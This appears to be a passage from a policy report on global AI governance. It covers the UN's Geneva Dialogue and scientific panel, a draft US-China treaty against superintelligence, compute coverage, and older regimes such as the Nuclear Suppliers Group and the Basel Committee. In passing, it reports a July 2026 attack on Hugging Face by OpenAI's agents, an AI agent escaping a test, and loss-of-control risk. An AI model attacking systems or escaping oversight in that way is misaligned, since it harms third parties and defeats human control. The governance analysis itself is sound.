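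The brief also suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as of how companies govern themselves. If governments accepted that, countries without AI developers would have a reason to be told about incidents at companies in San Francisco. A few weeks later, the EU's AI Office sent OpenAI its own questions about the breach, but there is no public evidence that the brief prompted them.

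### Geneva, July 2026

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley Park. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries.

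Developing countries mainly asked for the computing power, data, skills and institutions to build and govern AI themselves. The South Centre's *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement by an organization of developing countries, called for commitments backed by financing and measurable progress. Before the Dialogue, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that frontier developers are concentrated in two countries and that developing countries fear they may never catch up, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026).

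The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The two subjects overlap, so the governments' ranking does not necessarily mean that a forum of all states will always put development ahead of catastrophic risk, as the New Delhi summit did. The panel found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English, and that safeguards may miss local dangers, such as mobile money scams in East Africa. A Kenyan safety institute with more staff and computing power would serve both aims, though it would do much less about the risk of an American AI agent escaping from a test.

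The United States sent officials below ministerial level. Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The EU wanted an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

China supports the process and wants it to focus on development. When the Assembly appointed the panel in February, the Chinese delegate asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai have praised how quickly experts from many countries reached agreement in the panel's report. During the same week in Geneva, a Chinese government research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. Ten days later, China brought governments together in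 Shanghai to found its own organization.

Guterres made the most ambitious request about frontier models. According to a United Nations transcript, a session co-chair recalled that Guterres had called for common baselines for these systems and common methods to verify them.

His request did not become a point of agreement. The meeting's outcome, a co-chairs' summary published in September, lists four areas of "emerging convergence". According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they are that AI is promising if its opportunities are weighed against its risks, that gaps in computing power and skills decide which countries benefit, that human rights and especially children need protection, and that no government or company can govern AI alone. None of them mentions testing frontier models or loss of control.

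### Agreeing on "common understandings"

The second Dialogue will be in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and has a harder task. Its co-chairs must hold talks among governments "to agree on common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. The result will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. The Assembly may then also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

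The new co-chairs are the UN ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean state with roughly 50,000 people. South Korea makes most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and co-hosted the Seoul summit. Saint Kitts and Nevis has no comparable position in AI, but its ambassador will help choose the topics and lead the talks. A small country can therefore help set the agenda here without having AI chips of its own.

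Influencing the text will be harder. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes that, according to the first co-chairs, governments still disagree about the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". The resolution doesn't specify what happens if they fail to agree. To win American support, the text would probably have to leave out Guterres's common baselines.

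### Whether the process can bind those who hold the compute

The most common criticism is that none of this constrains the United States, China or their companies. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations, and the Dialogue doesn't even produce a resolution. According to Chatham House, a stronger agreement is unlikely for now because the United States has no incentive to limit its AI industry through a treaty when it could regulate that industry at home, and China can't accept checks that would let outsiders see confidential model weights and training methods. Guterres's call for ways to verify frontier systems conflicts with both positions.

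Supporters can reply that the UN bodies were never meant to enforce anything. At a discussion Brookings held in July, one participant said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor. Several others saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to influence AI governance, though some found the discussion abstract.

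A more practical reply is that institutions with real powers could use the panel's work. The American and Chinese governments have agreed to warn each other about serious incidents but haven't defined what counts as one. The panel, whose members include scientists from both countries, has defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Britain could put the same definition into its draft for the G20, and the EU's AI Office could use it when it judges companies' risk reports.

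This is a sensible way for a body without powers to have influence, but it depends on others using its work. No government or regulator is known to have adopted the panel's definition, and no developer is known to have changed a model because of its findings. In Geneva, 163 delegations could speak, and the few chosen as co-chairs have some control over the agenda. Any further influence would have to come through governments that already have authority over developers.

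### The panel's ties to industry

The sharpest criticism of the panel's independence comes from researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, including Virginia Dignum, who served on the advisory body that proposed the panel. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) point out that the panel named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology industry) but not how much each gave or on what conditions. The panel had also published no declarations of its members' interests. They stress that these gaps are not evidence that anyone has captured the panel.

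In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest.

The UN's formal answer is that the members serve in a personal capacity and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings. Resolution 79/325 requires them to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they are nominated and for as long as they serve, but it doesn't require the UN to publish the disclosures. The panel's publications also don't appear friendly to the companies. It criticized developers for controlling the evidence about their own products, and its brief on OpenAI's agents questioned how the whole industry trains them.

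Bias could still affect which subjects the panel chooses and whose data it trusts. Tucker and colleagues think the panel gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and too little to the harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent members. They also note that the panel warned against relying on developers' tests and then relied heavily on such evidence. A panel without access to models can't entirely avoid relying on developers, but it could state how much it trusts each source.

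Publishing the declarations would be an easy improvement. The European Medicines Agency already puts its experts' interests in a searchable database. Tucker and colleagues also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion, and reports that show where the scientists disagree.

### Oweke on science and politics

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, sees a more basic difficulty. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he argued that governments trust a scientific body that responds to their priorities, while scientists trust one that is free to tell governments what they don't want to hear. Too much government involvement damages the science, but governments may ignore a panel they have no part in.

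The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, deals with this through elaborate procedures. Governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, while scientists assess the evidence and write the reports. Each cycle takes six or seven years, compared with about three for the equivalent body for biodiversity.

The AI panel has no such arrangement. During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding its administration and more say in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution and left the panel to write its own rules. Governments also wanted to keep the panel at a distance from the UN's competing agencies, and did not want to place its secretariat in the UN's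 digital technology office. But that office's head now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other agencies.

Oweke also pointed out that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, and doubted whether governments could shield the panel from the industry's influence. But he thought the lack of government control gave the panel unusual freedom to choose its methods. To earn trust, it would have to be open about its procedures, show that it makes decisions independently and represent different perspectives. He saw no other institution with the same scope and membership to turn to if the panel failed to gain authority.

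The AI panel's design let it publish the Hugging Face brief about two months after the breach, without giving governments an opportunity to soften it. Under the climate panel's rules, the United States could have contested the summary of a report about an American company line by line. The disadvantage is that no government has endorsed the AI panel's findings, whereas member governments accept the wording of the climate panel's summaries before publication. The AI panel's warning about loss of control will need that acceptance in the talks before May 2027, including from the two governments that voted against its members.

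## Legitimacy and effectiveness in narrow coalitions

Some researchers propose the reverse of the UN process, giving a few states strong powers over AI worldwide. In November 2025, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from advanced AI, published the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty. The United States and China would at first govern the treaty alone. Whether that would be better than a universal forum depends on what makes a rule legitimate and effective.

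### The two standards

People can have different reasons to accept a rule as rightly made. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) draws on the political scientists Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt, who divide these reasons into three kinds:

- Input legitimacy comes from taking part, for example through elections and public debate.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from the procedures that turn this participation into decisions.
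- Output legitimacy comes from good results for the people affected.

Suppose a rule requires developers to test their models for hacking ability before release. Kenya would have an input reason to accept it if Kenyan delegates had voted on it, a throughput reason if the drafters had published their text and answered objections, and an output reason if the rule kept hackers out of Nairobi's hospital computers.

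Supporters of narrow coalitions defend them mainly by their results. The political theorists Erman and Furendal (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, warn that this view risks overlooking procedure, and they assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) suggest that AI should be under democratic control because it affects everyone, and that the form of control depends on why one values democracy. People who value it because it treats people as equals won't accept good results as a substitute, while those who value it because it tends to produce good decisions might let a small, competent group act in an emergency.

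Effectiveness has four parts. Coverage is the share of the relevant activity that a rule reaches, and compliance is how fully those covered obey it. Verification is other parties' ability to check compliance. Speed matters because a rule can arrive too late or fail to keep up with changes in the technology.

How much coverage is enough depends on the risk. Lifeboats on 80% of ferries make most passengers safer, but if 80% of developers refrain from building a system that could kill everyone, the other 20% may still build it.

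### A treaty with two governors

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU's strictest duties begin, and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners would have to keep any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility, and governments would restrict research that makes AI more capable.

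At about 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, a thousand H100s would reach the ban's threshold in 29 days. Sixteen H100s, the largest unmonitored cluster, would need about five years. The same arithmetic explains the ban on research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, 16 chips could do in about a week what had taken them five years.

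An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to every new decision, and either could veto the treaty's technical staff. The two would also set the budget and pay for it. Other states could join the treaty, and the Council could invite some of them to its discussions, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them.

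Training a model on a hundred H100s for a week would exceed 10^22 operations, so a university in São Paulo that wanted to do this would first need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present in the data center. Either could refuse. Brazil would have no equivalent power over a training run in California.

Scher and colleagues give several reasons for letting so few states govern the agreement. No agreement can work without the two states that lead AI development, and each will want to check the other with its own inspectors and intelligence services. Fewer parties can also change the rules faster. In an emergency, the head of the technical staff could lower a threshold immediately, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless both powers approved it. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to follow the two for security and access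 to permitted AI, or under pressure from sanctions if necessary.

The argument for a narrow coalition is strongest if AI is as dangerous as its proponents believe. They cite experts who put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. If that is even roughly right, a Kenyan has more reason to accept a rule that two foreign governments wrote in time than a fairer one that 193 governments were still negotiating when the catastrophe occurred. But the Kenyan might reasonably ask why those two governments should keep control of the rules after the emergency had passed.

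Scher and colleagues model their council on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, but their draft concentrates power much more. The IAEA board has 35 members, most of them elected by the other states, and it decides by vote. The draft also depends on the two powers agreeing to let inspectors see training code and data, a kind of access China currently refuses. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet and suggest starting with smaller steps to build confidence.

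### How much compute a few states cover

Epoch AI's national shares since 2022 give a rough measure of a coalition's coverage. Scher and colleagues estimated how long the nearest developer outside a halt would take to catch up.

| States in the agreement | Share of compute | Time before an outsider catches up |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | about six months |
| United States and China | 82% | likely a couple of years |
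| United States, China, the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | perhaps 88% | no estimate |

Including China adds only ten percentage points of compute but perhaps quadruples the time before outsiders catch up, because Chinese developers are the closest behind. The 88% figure is based on the assumption that the four chip suppliers hold a third of the remaining 18%. That share may be too high, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes Japan's role as marginal.

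Coverage is higher if it includes American companies' data centers abroad. Richardson and colleagues found that these companies accounted for 48% of investment in their sample. If they also operate 48% of the compute outside the United States and China, the two governments could cover about 91%.

Even 91% coverage would leave out 9% of the world's stock of chips, which at the end of 2025 was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, enough for 1,500 simultaneous month-long runs at the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues insist on finding existing chips because the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total.

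Including the chip suppliers in a coalition adds more to its control over future compute than to its coverage of compute in use today. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's compute grew 2.6-fold over the same year. At that pace, every 100 units of compute in use now would become 260 in a year, and 62% of that would come from chips not yet made. After two years the figure would be 85%. If the United States kept receiving 78% of new compute, the share 何 reported for early 2026, it would hold about 76% of the total after one year.

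A coalition that included Taiwan and the other suppliers could decide who received most of those 160 new units. The US government already claims authority over many of these exports, but its rules didn't cover the ASML machine it wanted to keep from being sold to China in 2019.

China would not accept Taiwan as a state under the draft treaty. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the treaty's principles and open its plants to inspection, as it already does for its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the IAEA and the United States. Taiwan, the most important supplier, would then have to follow the treaty's rules without being a party to it.

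### The case for letting more states in

Erman and Furendal (2026), in *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy*, ask what the world should control, who should have a say and how the rules should come about. The draft treaty specifies in detail what to control, but it leaves much of the question of who has a say to whichever states have the power to negotiate a seat.

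About a fifth of the world's people live in the United States and China, so roughly four fifths would live in countries without a seat on the first Council. All of them would be exposed to the danger the treaty is meant to prevent. They would also give up whatever medicines or economic growth more advanced AI might have brought, a loss that Scher and colleagues acknowledge. That loss would probably matter more in a poor country than in a rich one. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) treats democracy and justice as the two main normative concerns in AI governance, and the treaty raises both.

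A universal forum only partly solves the legitimacy problem of narrow coalitions. In the UN General Assembly, Saint Kitts and Nevis has the same vote as India, which has about 30,000 times as many people, and many delegates represent unelected governments. But India can at least object in public before a rule binds it.

States without a say in the rules also have less reason to help enforce them. Some of the chips smuggled into China appear to have passed through Malaysia, which had little part in the rules the United States wrote to restrict them. Epoch AI's highest estimate of smuggling by all routes implies that most of China's AI compute at the end of 2025 had been smuggled. A ban on training would make unmonitored chips even more valuable, and a government that gained nothing from the ban might make little effort to find them.

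An evader could also build quickly, since the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months (Finke, 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*). Scher and colleagues propose responding with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupting the project. These measures might work against one country, but using them against ten would be expensive and unpopular.

An agreement between two parties also ends if either one leaves. Finke looked at treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set out conditions for ending the treaty, and most concentrated on what happens when one state wants to leave. In 2001 the United States announced that it was leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defenses, and the treaty ended six months later. When North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving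 the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts the spread of nuclear weapons, the treaty continued to bind nearly every other country.

If the United States and China each had a 5% chance of leaving in any given year, their agreement would have a 36% chance of lasting ten years. Adding Kenya and Brazil would not change those odds by itself, because the treaty would still fail if either power left. More members would help only if they made leaving more costly, for example by restricting trade with a country that left. Finke suggests a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members could respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to compete. That is shorter than the period in most of the 86 agreements he used for comparison, and it would give other governments little time to change a great power's mind.

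### Certifying countries

A compromise is to let a small group of countries start the system but open it to any country that meets the standard. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions. Its auditors would check whether a government had adopted and enforced the agreed safety rules, and the government would remain responsible for its own companies.

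Members would enforce certification through trade. They could refuse to import products that contain or were made with AI from an uncertified country, and refuse to export AI chips there. If Malaysia lost its certificate, a software company in Kuala Lumpur could no longer sell its AI product in Germany, so it would have good reason to press its government to fix the problem.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets safety standards, and national governments decide whose airlines may land. In 2019 the US aviation regulator found that its Malaysian counterpart no longer met those standards, and Malaysian airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until the Malaysian regulator improved in 2022.

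The plan has advantages over a two-member council. A small state would know exactly what it had to do to join, and a state that hosted evaders would be penalized. But the strength of the penalty depends on the size of the market imposing it. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to stop buying American AI, and after the June 2026 shutoff few governments would want to cut themselves off voluntarily. The plan could therefore discipline Malaysia much more easily than the United States, which has 72% of the compute. Much of the plan's legitimacy would depend on who wrote the standard.

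Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* for keeping many overlapping forums instead of building one organization. They think that only a distributed system can keep up with AI, and that each task should involve as many stakeholders as it needs to be effective. This is close to what exists now, with safety institutes comparing tests and Britain taking its Manchester Compact to the G20. A network can spread methods quickly, but it can't force an unwilling government to act.

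Erman and Furendal argue in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that although companies may strengthen transparency and accountability, they lack the right kind of authority to make global governance democratic.

### Three older regimes

Small groups of states have written rules for the rest of the world before, with mixed results.

| Regime | Founders | Recent membership | Who has to follow the rules |
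|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 7 exporting states, 1975 | 48 states | members when they export, and in practice their customers |
| Basel Committee | central banks of rich economies, 1974 | 28 jurisdictions | banks in more than 100 countries |
| Financial Action Task Force | 15 states and the European Commission, 1989 | 40 members, with Russia suspended | more than 200 jurisdictions |

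India tested a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Seven exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreeing on what buyers of nuclear technology would have to promise. The buyers had no part in the agreement, and many developing countries complained that it undercut their right to peaceful nuclear technology under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 1992 the group's members have generally refused to sell reactors and fuel to countries without nuclear weapons unless those countries open all their nuclear sites to inspectors.

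The Nuclear Suppliers Group probably slowed some weapons programs, but the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan evaded its controls. His network sold Libya uranium enrichment equipment, using parts made in a Malaysian factory and shipped through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the UAE belonged to the group. China joined in 2004, 29 years after the first meeting. India is still outside, although the members exempted it from the inspection rule in 2008 at the urging of the United States. China has opposed India's admission, and one objection is enough to block it because the group works by consensus.

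The Basel Committee, which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses, is the best precedent for a deal between two powers. Its talks were going slowly in the 1980s, so American and British regulators agreed on a common standard in January 1987. Foreign banks then faced having to meet that standard to operate in New York and London. The full committee adopted an agreement the next year, and more than 100 countries eventually applied it, most of which had no seat on the committee.

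The rules spread widely, but their content was weaker. In 2004 the committee agreed to let large banks calculate their risks with their own models. British regulators approved the models of Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, in June 2007. Under those models it needed less capital, so it announced a higher dividend. That September, its customers lined up to withdraw their savings. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments also set their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

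After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee raised the minimum for the safest kind of capital from 2% of risk-weighted assets to 7%, including a buffer. In 2009 it also expanded from 13 jurisdictions to 27, adding countries including China, India, Brazil and Indonesia. This expansion came 35 years after the committee was founded, by which time its founding members had come to depend on those economies.

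The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force to fight the laundering of drug money, and the group wrote its first 40 recommendations in less than a year. The task force evaluates countries against its recommendations and publishes lists of those that fall short. The first list, in 2000, named 15 countries and territories, including Saint Kitts and Nevis, which changed its laws and left the list in 2002. Russia, also on the list, joined the task force in 2003.

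The Financial Action Task Force can't fine anyone, but banks treat its lists as a warning. Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of its GDP after it is listed. Even so, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of criminal proceeds. Members also get gentler treatment. The task force found in 2016 that the United States failed its standard on identifying the owners of companies, but never put it on a list.

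These regimes support much of the argument for starting small. All three reached far beyond their members, mainly because outsiders needed what the members controlled. However, formal compliance was better than the results, and two of the failures came from the narrow design. Khan used countries that had no stake in the rules, and the Basel Committee's members wrote a rule that suited their own largest banks. All three groups widened, but an AI agreement might not have three decades to do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that a halt between the two powers would last only a couple of years if other countries didn't join.

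### Waiting for a crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only after an AI disaster. They think poorly designed summits are only part of the problem. Consensus talks at the UN tend to produce the weakest text that everyone can accept, regulators know much less than the companies they regulate, and governments increasingly disagree about basic facts. When a disaster is visible enough, doing nothing suddenly becomes worse for governments than cooperating, and they give up objections they had defended for years.

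Wilkinson and colleagues' examples include the financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986. Cold War rivalry had blocked binding agreements on nuclear accidents, but five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires states to notify others of accidents whose radiation might cross borders. The examples also include COVID-19 as a warning, because the world's response was disjointed.

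From these cases they conclude that the response depends on whether leaders present the event as a shared threat, whether anyone has the accepted authority to act, whether working channels already exist, and whether the main states' interests align. Because the opportunity is short, they recommend preparing treaty texts in advance, with agreed "red lines" for unacceptable risks. They also recommend giving AI safety institutes formal powers to respond to emergencies and setting up diplomatic channels like the Cold War hotlines. They warn that states that don't prepare will have the new rules imposed on them.

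The argument fits the older regimes well, since India's nuclear test prompted the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the 2008 crisis widened the Basel Committee. But people tend to study the crises that led to new institutions and forget the others. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious and led to a UN brief and questions from the EU, but no binding international rule. It may take a much worse event to change the American position.

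The kind of disaster that comes first also matters. After banks failed in 2008, governments could still write better rules. Scher and colleagues want a treaty before superintelligence because they doubt that anyone could respond after losing control of it. For that risk, a crisis would help only if it were smaller and came early enough.

The Chatham House advice is safest where it would be useful even without a disaster. The Chernobyl convention specifies which accidents governments must report and to whom. The United States and China could agree on similar terms now for their planned warning channel.
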